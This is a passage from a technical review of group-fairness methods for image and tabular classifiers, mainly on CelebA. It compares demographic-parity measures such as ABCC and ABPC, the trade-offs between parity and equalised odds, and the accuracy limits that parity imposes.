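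However, Savani and colleagues acknowledge that the fine-tuning methods could optimise accuracy within a limit on the gap, whereas each output method was designed only to minimise its own fairness measure. They did not test group thresholds chosen to maximise accuracy within the same limit. Cruz and Hardt criticise a similar unequal comparison.

### Networks that infer gender

Penalties may also be closer to group thresholds than they appear. Lohaus and colleagues trained penalised networks on 72 pairs of CelebA attributes, with one attribute as the label and the other as the sensitive attribute, then tested how well a simple classifier could predict the sensitive attribute from each network's last layer. In 71 of the 72 pairs, a heavier penalty tended to make this easier. With "Attractive" as the label and gender as the sensitive attribute, the penalty made the networks' decisions depend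 less on gender, but the classifier's accuracy at predicting gender rose by more than 8 points, to 98%.

To find out how the networks used this information, Lohaus and colleagues built a network with two outputs. One output, f, predicts the label, and the other, g, predicts gender as a number near 0 or 1. They combined them into a single score:

F(x) = f(x) + a₁g(x) + a₂

The decision is yes if F is above zero, which requires f to be above −a₂ for a face with g = 0 and above −a₂ − a₁ for a face with g = 1. The combined network therefore applies a different threshold to each inferred gender, although its only input is a photograph.

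With suitable values of a₁ and a₂, it matched a penalised network's decisions about as well as a second penalised network trained from a different random start did. Lohaus and colleagues then replaced each person's g with a typical value for the other gender. For the most heavily penalised networks, this changed about 30% of the decisions on "Attractive", while retraining alone changed about 7%. On "Smiling", where the penalty had reduced the gap only from 15 to 10 points, few decisions changed and the test was inconclusive.

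If a penalised network mostly learns group thresholds, developers could set those thresholds directly and avoid retraining for every value of λ. The two-output network does this. On "Attractive", its accuracy was 76.98% with 80% of the gap removed, almost the same as with thresholds based on recorded gender.

### Replies from the defenders

The main practical objection to group thresholds is that a face system would have to ask for each person's group, look it up or infer it from the photograph. The two-output network infers gender with about 98% accuracy on CelebA, but some users will also object to having their gender inferred.

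Different thresholds may also be illegal. In the United States, a 1991 amendment to Title VII, the federal law on employment discrimination, prohibits different cutoff scores by race or sex in employment tests, even when the purpose is to help a disadvantaged group. Lohaus and colleagues say EU law is more permissive.

This objection may apply to penalties too. Lohaus and colleagues argue that a penalised network that behaves as if it had group thresholds also treats people differently because of their gender, and is likely to be unlawful in many of the same situations. This is a legal argument, not a court ruling, and they call for a change in the law to permit such methods.

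This criticism applies less to adversaries that act on internal features, because they are meant to remove the information about gender that such thresholds would need. Lohaus and colleagues did not test these adversaries and do not expect the same result, though they note that such methods usually lose more accuracy. This reasoning is weaker for an adversary that receives only the score, as in Han and colleagues' experiment, because Madras and colleagues found that such an adversary left the features as informative about age as before.

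Defenders can also reject accuracy as the standard. In CelebA, accuracy on "Attractive" means agreement with the annotators' taste. A developer who regards the difference between women's and men's labels as a bias to remove has to depart from those labels, so some loss of accuracy is intended. This argument is much weaker for "Smiling" or "Eyeglasses", where the label records something visible in the photograph rather than a matter of taste. Most of the evidence for levelling down on CelebA comes from labels of that kind.

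## Why a smaller gap on one fairness measure can leave another large

Much of the disagreement between these studies depends on which gap they report. In Han and colleagues' CelebA results for gender, REG left a gap of 2.00 points in mean scores but 30.03 points in decisions. On the Adult dataset, three of the penalties in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* nearly closed the gap in positive decisions and more than doubled the gap in true-positive rates. Such results can arise without bad luck or faulty code, because each fairness measure summarises a different part of a classifier's behaviour, and the others can still vary widely when one is zero.

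### Equal means, different scores

Han and colleagues illustrate the problem with eleven scores. Group 0 has four scores of 0.4 and one of 0.9, and group 1 has six scores of 0.5. The means are equal:

(4 × 0.4 + 0.9) / 5 = 0.5

ΔDP_c is therefore 0, and a penalty on the difference in mean scores would also be 0. But at a threshold of 0.5, everyone in group 1 gets a positive prediction and only one person in five in group 0 does, so ΔDP_b is 0.8. The table shows every range of thresholds at which the groups differ.

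| Threshold | Yes in group 0 | Yes in group 1 | Group 1 minus group 0 | Width of range | Difference × width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.4, up to 0.5 | 0.2 | 1.0 | +0.8 | 0.1 | +0.08 |
| Above 0.5, up to 0.9 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.2 | 0.4 | −0.08 |

The values in the last column add up to 0, which is ΔDP_c, but their absolute values add up to 0.16, which is ABCC. In the means, group 1's large advantage over a narrow range of thresholds cancels out group 0's small advantage over a wide range.

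REG's gender result on CelebA shows the same kind of cancellation. Its ABCC of 22.42 is the sum of two areas, one where women have the higher rate of positive decisions and one where men do. Its ΔDP_c of 2.00 is the difference between those areas. The areas must therefore be 12.21 and 10.21, although the published figures don't show which belongs to women. The plain network's ABCC and ΔDP_c were equal, so its gap never reversed direction. About a quarter of the change in the mean-score gap therefore came from men gaining an advantage at some thresholds, and the rest from women's advantage shrinking at others.

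Han and colleagues describe the weakness of ΔDP_c using moments, which are the averages of the scores, their squares, their cubes and so on. ΔDP_c compares only the average scores. In the example, it therefore does not measure the difference in the average squared score, which is 0.29 in group 0 and 0.25 in group 1.

### Parity at one threshold

A classifier can also satisfy parity at one threshold and violate it at another. Han and colleagues give an example with scores of 0.35 and 0.55 in group 0 and 0.45 and 0.65 in group 1. At a threshold of 0.5, one person in each group gets a yes, so ΔDP_b is 0. At 0.6, nobody in group 0 and half of group 1 get a yes, so ΔDP_b is 0.5. (*Retiring ΔDP* prints 0.67, which is a slip.) The mean scores are 0.45 and 0.55, so ΔDP_c is 0.1 even when ΔDP_b is 0. REG's age result on CelebA also has a small ΔDP_b (2.10) and a much larger ΔDP_c (14.02).

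Thresholds change in practice. Han and colleagues mention doctors who use a different threshold for diagnosing a disease when it runs in the patient's family. Someone who uses a face classifier to pick the top tenth of each batch of photographs also sets a new threshold for each batch.

A short proof connects the three measures. A face with a score of 0.7 gets a yes at every threshold up to 0.7, which is 70% of the thresholds between 0 and 1. Any score is in this sense the share of thresholds at which the face gets a yes. If r_A(t) is the share of group A with a score of at least t, the mean score of the group is therefore

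m_A = ∫₀¹ r_A(t) dt

The cumulative curve F_A(t) gives the share of the group with a score of t or less, so r_A(t) = 1 − F_A(t), except at thresholds that coincide exactly with a score. Those isolated points don't affect an area. The gap between the cumulative curves at t is then the same as the gap in positive decisions at t, and

ABCC = ∫₀¹ | F_A(t) − F_B(t) | dt = ∫₀¹ ΔDP_b(t) dt

The thresholds run from 0 to 1, a range of length 1, so this integral is the average of ΔDP_b over all thresholds. For the mean scores,

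ΔDP_c = | ∫₀¹ (r_A(t) − r_B(t)) dt | ≤ ∫₀¹ | r_A(t) − r_B(t) | dt = ABCC

ABCC and ΔDP_c are equal only if the same group has the larger share of scores above the threshold at every threshold where the groups differ. In the example with four scores, group 1's share is never the smaller one, and both measures are 0.10.

Han and colleagues also show that ΔDP_b equals ΔDP_c at some threshold, assuming that ΔDP_b changes smoothly with the threshold. This result fails for the four scores, where ΔDP_b is always 0 or 0.5 and never 0.10, but it should hold approximately for a test set with thousands of different scores. A researcher who can choose the threshold after seeing the results can therefore nearly always find one where ΔDP_b is as small as ΔDP_c. A small ΔDP_b is much better evidence if the researcher fixed the threshold in advance.

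### How far scores differ and how many differ

ABCC and ABPC measure the mismatch between two score distributions in different ways. Han and colleagues show that each is the cost of moving one group's scores until they match the other's. For ABCC, the cost is the average distance moved. In the example with eleven scores, four fifths of group 0 would have to move up by 0.1 and one fifth would have to move down by 0.4:

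0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.16

ABPC is twice the share of scores that would have to move for the two groups' distributions to match, no matter how far they move. If everyone in one group scored 0.50 and everyone in the other scored 0.51, ABCC would be 0.01, but ABPC would be 2, its maximum.

Han and colleagues propose that a measure of demographic parity should be zero exactly when parity holds, and should keep the same value under any reversible rescaling of the scores. They prove that ABPC meets both criteria. ABCC meets only the first, which is why halving the scores of the eight invented faces cut it from 0.30 to 0.15. A debiasing method can therefore lower ABCC somewhat by squeezing all the scores together, without making the groups any harder to tell apart.

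ABPC's drawback is that it is harder to estimate. For ABCC, it is enough to count the share of each group's scores that fall below each value. ABPC needs a smooth density curve, and Han and colleagues obtain one by kernel density estimation, which replaces every score with a small bell-shaped bump and averages the bumps:

f(x) = (1 / Nh) Σ K((x − sᵢ) / h)

Here N is the number of faces in the group, sᵢ is a score, K is the bell curve and h is the bandwidth, which sets the width of the bumps. The squared error shrinks in proportion to 1/N for the ABCC estimate, but only in proportion to 1/N^0.8 for the ABPC estimate. Cutting the typical error to a tenth therefore takes 100 times as many faces for ABCC and about 316 times as many for ABPC. In a test on synthetic data, ABCC had the smallest relative error at different sample sizes, and mutual information, which a perfect adversary would minimise,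 had the largest.

### ABPC values that are too small to be exact

CelebA's test set is large enough that the slower convergence should matter little, but the published ABPC figures have another problem. Split the area between the two density curves at any threshold t. On each side of t, the area is at least as large as the difference between the groups' shares of scores on that side, which is ΔDP_b. So

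ABPC ≥ 2 × ΔDP_b(t), for every t

*Retiring ΔDP* gives only a weaker bound, that ABPC is at least ΔDP_c, and all its CelebA figures satisfy it. The stronger bound follows from the same definitions, but arithmetic on the published figures shows that four of the six ABPC values violate it.

| Sensitive attribute | Method | ABPC, published | Smallest possible value, 2 × ΔDP_b | Possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
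| Age | MLP | 46.70 | 88.34 | no |
| Age | REG | 65.69 | 4.20 | yes |
| Age | ADV | 16.73 | 24.62 | no |
| Gender | MLP | 43.61 | 84.42 | no |
| Gender | REG | 19.36 | 60.06 | no |
| Gender | ADV | 4.00 | 3.82 | yes |

The likely cause is in the code that Han and colleagues published with the measure. The code estimates each density curve with bell-shaped bumps but adds up the area only between 0 and 1, so it leaves out half the area of any bump centred on a score of exactly 0 or 1.

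The plain network's scores seem to lie mostly near 0 or 1. Its age gap is 44.17 points at a threshold of 0.5 and averages 44.11 points over all thresholds, as expected if few scores fall in between. If half of every bump were lost, the computed ABPC would be about equal to ΔDP_b instead of at least twice as large. It would then be about 44 for age and 42 for gender, close to the published 46.70 and 43.61. Many textbooks include a factor of one half in the definition of this distance, which would produce similar figures, but the published code omits it.

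Lost area doesn't fully explain REG's ABPC on gender, because losing half the area would still leave it at about 30 or more, and the published figure is 19.36. The smoothing may also have merged nearby clusters of scores that belonged to different groups, or the figure may be a misprint. Three of the six ABPC averages for the ACS-Income dataset are also below the bound, though by less. For example, the plain network's figure for gender is 14.74 when it should be at least 18.28.

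This undermines a striking CelebA result, in which REG raised ABPC on age from 46.70 to 65.69 and so seemed to make the score distributions less alike. The plain network's true ABPC was at least 88.34, and REG's is unknown. If REG moved scores away from 0 and 1, less of the area would fall outside the range, and the computed ABPC could rise even as the true one fell. ABCC is safer because it is computed from simple counts without smoothing. It fell from 44.11 to 17.21, and all six CelebA values for ABCC are at least as large as the corresponding ΔDP_c, as they should be.

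### The largest gap at any threshold

ABCC has a weakness of its own, which is that an average can hide a large gap over a narrow range of thresholds. Jin, Li and Feng (2024), in *On the Maximal Local Disparity of Fairness-Aware Classifiers*, propose measuring the largest gap instead:

MCDP = maximum over t of | F_A(t) − F_B(t) |

The largest value of ΔDP_b across all thresholds is called the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. For the eleven scores it is 0.8, while ABCC is 0.16. Halving all the scores changes ABCC but not the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, because the threshold that gives the largest gap is halved too.

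The parity measures now form a chain:

ΔDP_c ≤ ABCC ≤ largest ΔDP_b ≤ ABPC / 2

If one value in the chain is small, every value to its left is also small, but those to its right may still be large. REG minimises the mean-score gap, which is at the far left.

Jin and colleagues found that two classifiers trained on the Adult dataset ranked in opposite orders by ABCC and by largest gap. A network trained with fair mixup had an ABCC of 0.066 and a largest gap of 0.240. A network trained with their own penalty had a slightly worse ABCC of 0.072 but a largest gap of 0.136.

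The penalty works on MCDP directly. The share of scores below a threshold changes in jumps, which give training no gradient, so the method replaces each jump with a steep sigmoid. For each batch, training finds the threshold with the largest gap and penalises the gap there. The comparison with other methods used a ResNet-18 on CelebA to predict "Attractive", with gender as the sensitive attribute. The model chosen for each method was the fairest one that kept at least 95% of the plain network's AP on validation data, so none of these networks is close to parity. The figures are percentages averaged over five runs.

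| Method | AP | ABCC | Largest ΔDP_b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 84.62 | 37.20 | 54.85 |
| Adversary | 84.04 | 30.72 | 47.45 |
| Mean-score penalty | 82.52 | 21.33 | 36.40 |
| Fair mixup | 80.70 | 14.15 | 35.52 |
| ABCC penalty | 80.71 | 15.70 | 28.94 |
| Largest-gap penalty | 80.32 | 16.03 | 23.10 |

Fair mixup had the lowest ABCC of these methods, a third lower than the mean-score penalty's, but its gap at the worst threshold was hardly any smaller. The largest-gap penalty had a somewhat higher ABCC than fair mixup, but its gap at the worst threshold was 12 points smaller. The comparison also includes a penalty on ABCC itself, which Han and colleagues had left for future work. When the label was "Wavy Hair", the ABCC penalty had the lowest ABCC (13.67) and the largest-gap penalty had the smallest gap at the worst threshold (20.29), so each did best on the measure it was trained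 to reduce.

Jin and colleagues also report a column called ΔDP, which they define as the difference in mean scores. The plain network's value of 54.32 doesn't fit that definition, because a difference in mean scores can't exceed the ABCC, which is 37.20. The column most likely compares decisions at a threshold of 0.5. If so, the plain network's gap at its worst threshold is hardly larger than its gap at 0.5.

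The largest gap across thresholds can overstate unfairness when many scores are close together. On a dataset of bank customers, a network trained with fair mixup gave many people scores around 0.02, and the largest gap was 0.118. Jin and colleagues therefore propose a version that finds the smallest gap within a distance ε of each threshold, then takes the largest of those values. The same network's figure falls to 0.055 with ε at 0.05 and to 0.013 with ε at 0.1. This makes the measure less sensitive to a narrow spike, but it can hide a gap that matters to someone whose actual threshold lies in the spike. The choice of ε also changes how the methods rank.

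### Parity and equal error rates

All the measures in the chain concern demographic parity, and bringing every one of them to zero would still say nothing about whether the classifier makes its mistakes equally often in both groups. When base rates differ, it usually can't do both. Let p_A be the base rate of group A. The share of the group that gets a yes consists of its true positives and its false positives:

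share of yes in A = p_A × TPR_A + (1 − p_A) × FPR_A

TPR and FPR are the true-positive and false-positive rates. Under equalised odds, both rates are the same in the two groups, so the subscripts disappear, and subtracting the share for B from the share for A gives

difference in shares = (TPR − FPR)(p_A − p_B)

If a classifier has the same true positive rate (TPR) and the same false positive rate (FPR) in two groups, it can satisfy demographic parity only if the groups have equal base rates or TPR equals FPR. When TPR equals FPR, the classifier labels positive and negative faces as positive at the same rate, so its decisions carry no information about the true label.

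In Rajabi and colleagues' CelebA training set, the base rates for "Attractive" are 67.91% for women and 27.93% for men. A classifier with a true-positive rate of 80% and a false-positive rate of 20% in both groups would satisfy equalised odds exactly but have a parity gap of 0.60 × 39.98, or about 24 points. No adversary or penalty can remove this conflict between the two measures, because it comes from the difference in base rates in the labels.

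Equal opportunity is less demanding because it compares only true-positive rates. A useful classifier can satisfy both it and parity, but the false-positive rates then have to differ, and a table that reports only those two measures would not show the difference. On CelebA, the Cauchy–Schwarz (CS) penalty left a parity gap of 0.98 points and an equal-opportunity gap of 1.53 points, with an accuracy of 65.05%. If both gaps were zero, that accuracy and the base rates above would imply a false-positive rate about 25 points higher for men than for women. Because the gaps are not quite zero, the actual difference could be several points larger or smaller.

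### When a parity penalty widens the other gap

Tests of the same penalties on Adult, with gender as the sensitive attribute, show that the two gaps can move differently. *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* reports its figures as percentages.

| Penalty | Parity gap | Equal-opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.52 | 8.43 |
| Mean-score gap | 1.29 | 20.15 |
| MMD | 2.47 | 17.53 |
| HSIC | 2.66 | 18.47 |
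| Prejudice Remover | 0.71 | 12.45 |
| CS | 2.42 | 2.27 |

Four of the five penalties widened the equal-opportunity gap while nearly closing the parity gap. HSIC more than doubled the equal-opportunity gap even though it compares whole distributions, so using a stronger measure of parity does not prevent that gap from widening. The CS penalty narrowed both gaps, which is mathematically possible, but its formula does not use the true labels, so it is not guaranteed to do the same on other data.

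On CelebA, all five penalties narrowed both gaps. The contrast with Adult is probably due to the different starting points. The plain network on CelebA exaggerated the 40-point difference in the labels and had an equal-opportunity gap of 35.67 points in the same direction, so reducing the women's advantage narrowed both gaps. On Adult, the equal-opportunity gap was already small, and most of the parity gap came from the difference in base rates. If a penalty keeps reducing the parity gap after the true-positive rates have become equal, it will make them unequal again in the other direction.

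Rivas and Frank (2026), in *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, recorded such a reversal. They trained a logistic regression and a small neural network on the Adult dataset. Their "adversarial training" means training on inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to cause wrong predictions, so that the classifier learns to resist such attacks. It doesn't involve an adversary that guesses people's gender. They also added a parity budget, a limit on the squared gap between the groups' mean scores. The weight of the penalty rises while the squared gap exceeds the limit.

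Each gap is the men's rate minus the women's, so a negative gap means the women's rate is higher. The table compares attack-resistant training with and without a budget of 0.015, which allows a mean-score gap of about 12 points. The figures are for unaltered test data, in percentage points, averaged over three runs.

| | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Parity gap, no budget | 18.48 | 18.30 |
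| Parity gap, with budget | 9.13 | 10.04 |
| True-positive gap, no budget | +17.32 | +8.74 |
| True-positive gap, with budget | −2.97 | −8.70 |
| Change in men's true-positive rate | −15.75 | −11.20 |
| Change in women's true-positive rate | +4.54 | +6.23 |

The budget halved the parity gap, and on average women ended up with the higher true-positive rate. Reporting only the size of the equal-opportunity gap, as most papers do, would have hidden this change. For the neural network, the gap went from 8.74 in men's favour to 8.70 in women's. Most of the shift came from men receiving fewer correct positive decisions, so this is partly another case of levelling down.

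A tighter budget widened the true-positive gap. At the strictest setting, on attacked test data, the logistic regression had a parity gap of only 0.25 points but a true-positive gap of −19.87. The neural network's gaps were 2.91 and −22.50. The mean-score penalty's equal-opportunity gap of 20.15 in the earlier table is about the same size and may also be a reversal, although the published figure has no sign.

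Rivas and Frank split the parity gap into three parts that explain how this happens:

parity gap = p_A (TPR_A − TPR_B) + (1 − p_A)(FPR_A − FPR_B) + (p_A − p_B)(TPR_B − FPR_B)

If men are group A, the part with p_A − p_B is positive for any useful classifier, because a larger share of men than women in Adult have a high income. To bring the total to zero, training has to make the true-positive part or the false-positive part negative. The formula doesn't determine which, so a parity figure alone doesn't show the direction of the equal-opportunity gap. In an extreme case where half of each group is positive, a classifier that is always right about group A and always wrong about group B predicts positive for half of each group. It satisfies parity exactly, but its equal-opportunity gap is 100 percentage points.

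The algebra holds for any dataset, but the measured reversal is less certain. The standard deviations of the true-positive gaps were 4 to 5 points, so the logistic regression's gap of −2.97 could easily be zero or slightly positive in another run. The gap changed direction in 18 of the 24 combinations of model, attack strength and run. Rivas and Frank did not apply the same budget to ordinary training, so they can't tell whether resistance to attacks affects where the gap reverses.

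### Changing only the person's sex

Counterfactual fairness requires the prediction for a person to stay the same if only the sensitive attribute changes. Earlier studies found that, with tabular data, a classifier that meets this condition can also treat the groups equally. In *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?*, Jung, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested whether this also happens with face images.

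The same person can't be photographed with a different sex, so an image-editing model changed features such as facial hair, the jawline and the brow ridge in CelebA test photographs. Five annotators rejected poor edits, which left 230 of 720 pairs. Five other annotators judged that about 97% of the remaining edits had changed the apparent sex correctly, and that other features, such as smiling and hair colour, were preserved about 96% of the time.

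The task was to predict blond hair. Jung and colleagues measured what they call counterfactual disparity, the share of pairs for which the prediction changed after the edit. They also measured the equalised-odds gap on the ordinary test set, taking the larger of the gaps for blond and non-blond faces. One of the methods they tested, counterfactual pairing, penalises any difference between the network's internal features for a photograph and its edited version. Their own method, counterfactual knowledge distillation, is explained below. The figures are percentages.

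| Method | Accuracy | Predictions changed by editing sex | Equalised-odds gap | Predictions changed by editing hair length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 95.53 | 10.26 | 47.10 | 15.27 |
| Counterfactual pairing | 94.10 | 2.53 | 51.01 | 20.37 |
| Counterfactual knowledge distillation | 93.08 | 4.44 | 13.23 | 10.85 |

Counterfactual pairing removed three quarters of the counterfactual disparity, but the equalised-odds gap grew by 4 points. That rise could be due to chance, but the gap clearly did not shrink. On LFW, another set of face photographs, the disparity fell by half while the equalised-odds gap rose slightly, from 7.66 to 8.74.

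Jung and colleagues attribute this to features that correlate with sex but are not caused by it, such as hair length. Editing a man's jawline and beard leaves his hair short. The pairing penalty trains the network to ignore the jawline and beard, and the network then relies more on hair length, which does not vary within the edited pairs. The network makes the same prediction for both versions of a photograph but still treats women and men differently as groups, because their hair differs. The last column supports this explanation, since changing hair length altered more predictions after the pairing penalty was applied than before. In an artificial version of the task, where Jung and colleagues could control the correlation between the two features, the pairing penalty failed to bring the groups closer when the correlation was strong.

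They also prove that a counterfactually fair classifier's equalised-odds gap cannot exceed its greatest sensitivity to such a feature. They found that the plain network relied less on hair length than the one trained with the pairing penalty, so they used the plain network as a teacher. For each pair, they averaged the teacher's internal features for the original and edited photographs, and trained a new network to reproduce that average for both. The equalised-odds gap fell to 13.23 points, and the new network was still much less sensitive to edits of sex than the plain one.

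On CelebA, a group-fairness training method called MFD, which aims to make a network's features similar across groups, cut the equalised-odds gap to 19.00 and the counterfactual disparity to 4.61. On LFW, it cut the equalised-odds gap from 7.66 to 2.15 but the disparity only from 18.06 to 16.07. An adversary like the one Han and colleagues used should also discourage reliance on hair length, because it penalises any information about gender in the score, whatever its source, but Jung and colleagues did not test one.

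## How much accuracy demographic parity must cost

On CelebA, an adversary or a strong penalty that nearly equalises women's and men's rates of positive decisions on "Attractive" lowers accuracy from 78% or 79% to about 65%. Any method that equalised these rates would lose some accuracy, because the rate of "Attractive" labels differs by 40 points between women and men. The rest of the loss comes from how the method trains the network. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (Zhao and Gordon, 2019) proves a lower limit on the errors of every classifier that satisfies parity, and this limit can be calculated for CelebA from label counts alone.

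### The least error that parity allows

Take one group with base rate p, and let r be the share of the group that gets a yes. False positives raise r above p and false negatives lower it, so

r − p = FP − FN

where FP and FN are shares of the whole group. The group's error rate is FP + FN, which cannot be smaller than the difference between them:

error ≥ | r − p |

Four of the eight invented faces are in group A. Three of these four get a yes, but only two have a positive label, so at least a quarter of the group's decisions must be wrong. The group's actual error rate is exactly a quarter.

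For two groups, the distance between the base rates cannot exceed the length of a detour through the two rates of positive decisions:

| p_A − p_B | ≤ | p_A − r_A | + | r_A − r_B | + | r_B − p_B |

The middle term is ΔDP_b, and each outer term is at most that group's error rate. This gives Zhao and Gordon's bound:

error in A + error in B ≥ | p_A − p_B | − ΔDP_b

Under exact parity, the two groups' error rates add up to at least the base-rate gap, so at least one group has an error rate of half the gap or more. No stronger bound holds in general. For example, if the label records group membership, the base-rate gap is 1. A classifier that always predicts the positive label satisfies parity and is right about everyone in one group and wrong about everyone in the other, so its error rates also add up to 1.

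Zhao and Gordon extend the result to internal features. In this version, the best adversary's success, measured with Madras and colleagues' score, replaces ΔDP_b. If training hides gender from every possible adversary, then for any classifier that uses those features, the error rates of the two gender groups sum to at least the full base-rate gap.

### The ceiling on CelebA

The bound treats the two groups equally, but accuracy gives more weight to the larger one. Let w_A and w_B be the groups' shares of the dataset. Under exact parity both groups have the same rate of positive decisions, r, so

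overall error ≥ w_A | r − p_A | + w_B | r − p_B |

Moving r towards one group's base rate saves errors in that group and adds them in the other. The cheapest choice is to set r at the larger group's base rate and change decisions only in the smaller group:

overall error ≥ smaller group's share × | p_A − p_B |

Even a predictor with access to every true label would lose this much accuracy. If some parity gap remains, it is subtracted from the base-rate gap before the multiplication.

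In Rajabi and colleagues' training set, the base rates for the "Attractive" label are 67.9% for women and 27.9% for men. *Implicit Diversity in Image Summarization* (2019) reports that women appear in 77% of the images labelled "Attractive". With the group sizes in *FFB*, that implies nearly the same base rates, about 68% and 28%.

The base rates for age can be estimated from the plain network's results in the same benchmark. Its parity gap on age was 41.90 points, its true-positive gap 18.83 and its false-positive gap 18.59, if its equalised-odds figure is the sum of the last two. Combined with its overall accuracy and F1 score (a combination of precision and recall), these figures give a base-rate gap of about 46 points, with base rates of 62% for young faces and 15% for older ones. The same calculation for gender gives 40.0 points, exactly the gap in the training labels, so the estimate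 for age is probably close.

| Label | Sensitive attribute | Base rates | Gap | Smaller group's share | Accuracy a perfect predictor loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Attractive" | Gender | 68%, 28% | 40 | 42% | 17 points |
| "Attractive" | Age | 62%, 15% | 46 | 22% | 10 points |
| "Wavy Hair" | Gender | 45%, 14% | 31 | 42% | 13 points |
| "Smiling" | Gender | 54%, 41% | 13 | 42% | 6 points |

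The highest possible accuracy for "Attractive" under exact parity is therefore about 83% for gender and 90% for age. To reach 83%, a perfect predictor would keep its predictions for women unchanged and wrongly label another 40% of men as attractive. To reach 90%, it would wrongly label 46% of older people as attractive. The gap between groups is wider for age, but the accuracy limit is higher because older people make up less than a quarter of the dataset. As Zhao and Gordon point out, overall error can be small even when the error for a minority group is large.

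### Accuracies near 65%

The next table compares the ceilings, adjusted for the gap each method left, with accuracies from two studies. The ADV and REG rows are from Han and colleagues, and the other rows are from *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer*. All figures are percentages.

| Sensitive attribute | Method | ΔDP_b | Ceiling | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | ADV | 1.91 | 84 | 65.25 |
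| Gender | CS | 0.98 | 84 | 65.05 |
| Gender | HSIC | 2.24 | 84 | 63.39 |
| Gender | Mean-score penalty | 0.46 | 84 | 62.42 |
| Age | REG | 2.10 | 90 | 66.28 |
| Age | Mean-score penalty | 2.43 | 90 | 66.78 |
| Age | CS | 1.28 | 90 | 65.33 |
| Age | ADV | 12.31 | 92 | 59.48 |

ADV and CS give nearly the same results on gender, though on different networks. On age, the results of the two mean-score penalties, one of which is REG, differ by no more than half a point. The accuracy loss may therefore depend more on how much of the gap a method closes than on which method is used.

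The evidence for this is weak. ADV's result on age does not fit, since it had the lowest accuracy in the table and by far the largest remaining gap. The match between ADV and CS on gender could also be a coincidence, since CS's accuracy varied by almost 4 points from run to run. The accuracies also do not follow the ceilings, since CS was almost equally accurate on age and gender even though the ceiling is 6 points higher for age.

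A matched comparison would require training an adversary and several penalties on the same network, photographs and data split. Researchers would raise each method's λ to reach the same series of gaps, say 20, 10, 5 and 2 points, and choose the settings on validation faces. After several runs of each, they would compare test accuracy at equal ΔDP_b and also report ABCC. Chuang and Mroueh's curves for CelebA come closest to this comparison, but they plot average precision against the gap in mean scores.

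### Why the bound is loose

A real network may not be able to reach the 84% ceiling, because the bound counts only the surplus of one kind of error over the other. If a classifier wrongly accepts 20% of a group and wrongly rejects another 20%, its error rate is 40%, but its rate of positive decisions equals the base rate, so the bound is zero. The plain network in Han and colleagues' table has a larger gender gap than the labels, so the bound is zero for it too, yet it misclassifies 21% of the faces.

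Subtracting the 16 points from the plain network's 79% would be a mistake in the other direction. It would give 63% and make ADV's 65% look better than the best possible result. An imperfect classifier usually has cheaper decisions to change. Suppose a face has a probability η of carrying the label, given everything the network can learn from the photograph. Reversing the better decision then lowers expected accuracy by

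| 2η − 1 |

Let η be the probability that the positive label is correct. For a perfect predictor, η is always 0 or 1, so reversing a decision always loses one correct answer. At η = 0.55, a reversal loses 0.1 correct answers on average. Closing a 40-point gap by accepting more men changes about 17% of all decisions. If those men had an average η of 0.35, each change would lose an average of 0.3 correct answers, and accuracy would fall by about 5 points, compared with 17 for a perfect predictor.

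Zhao and Gordon's own experiment shows how loose the bound can be. They trained a network with three hidden layers on the Adult income data, against an adversary that predicts gender from the last hidden layer. The base rates are 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women, a gap of 19.7 points. The figures are percentages, and the third column is the sum of the error rates for men and women.

| λ | Accuracy | Sum of error rates | Parity gap | Least possible sum |
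|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 84.3 | 27.5 | 18.9 | 0.8 |
| 0.1 | 84.1 | 27.8 | 19.0 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 83.8 | 28.6 | 11.3 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 83.4 | 29.5 | 3.2 | 16.5 |
| 50 | 79.9 | 36.0 | 2.8 | 16.9 |

Raising λ to 5 removed most of the parity gap. The minimum possible sum of errors rose by almost 16 points, but the actual sum rose by only 2, and accuracy fell by less than 1 point. The network already made enough errors that it could approach parity mainly by redistributing them.

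In the last row, raising λ from 5 to 50 narrowed the gap by another 0.4 points but lowered accuracy by 3.5 points. A crude alternative would be to predict a low income for a random eighth of people and use the λ = 5 network for the rest. This would reach the same 2.8-point gap with an accuracy of about 82.4%, so at least 2.5 of the 3.5 points were avoidable.

On CelebA, I roughly estimate that group-specific thresholds would keep accuracy at 73% or more at parity, which suggests a similar split. Parity itself would account for at most about 6 of the 14 points that ADV lost on gender, and ADV's training would account for the rest. This split is only approximate because the networks differ.

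### Estimates of the reachable curve

Dehdashtian, Sadeghi and Boddeti (2024), in *Utility-Fairness Trade-Offs and How to Find Them*, distinguish two trade-off curves. The label-space curve depends only on the joint distribution of the labels and the sensitive attribute, and no algorithm can do better than it. The CelebA ceilings above are in effect points on this curve. The data-space curve is the best trade-off a classifier can achieve from the available inputs, here the photographs. Reaching a point between the two curves would require extra data. For equal opportunity, the label-space curve is flat at 100% accuracy, because a perfect predictor already has equal true-positive rates.

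To estimate the data-space curve, their method, U-FaTE, trains a network to extract features from the images. A second component transforms these features so that they depend strongly on the label and weakly on the sensitive attribute. This component measures dependence with a quantity similar to HSIC and computes the best transformation directly from a formula, so it doesn't need an adversary. As with a fairness penalty, λ sets how much weight goes to reducing dependence on the sensitive attribute relative to predicting the label. An ordinary classifier then learns to predict the label from the new features. Repeating the process for values of λ from 0 to nearly 1 traces the curve.

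Dehdashtian and colleagues compared their estimates of the trade-off with existing fair-training methods and with features from more than 1,000 pre-trained image models, on CelebA and other datasets. Most of these methods and features were far from the estimated curve. They also report that earlier methods based on adversaries or HSIC were unstable, covered only part of the curve, or gave worse trade-offs. This suggests that much of the published accuracy loss is avoidable. But a trained system produced the estimated curve, so the true limit may be even higher.

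Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, start from a formula for the most accurate classifier within a permitted parity gap. With women as the group that gets more positive decisions, it says yes when

η ≥ ½ + t / (2 × women's share) for a woman

η ≥ ½ − t / (2 × men's share) for a man

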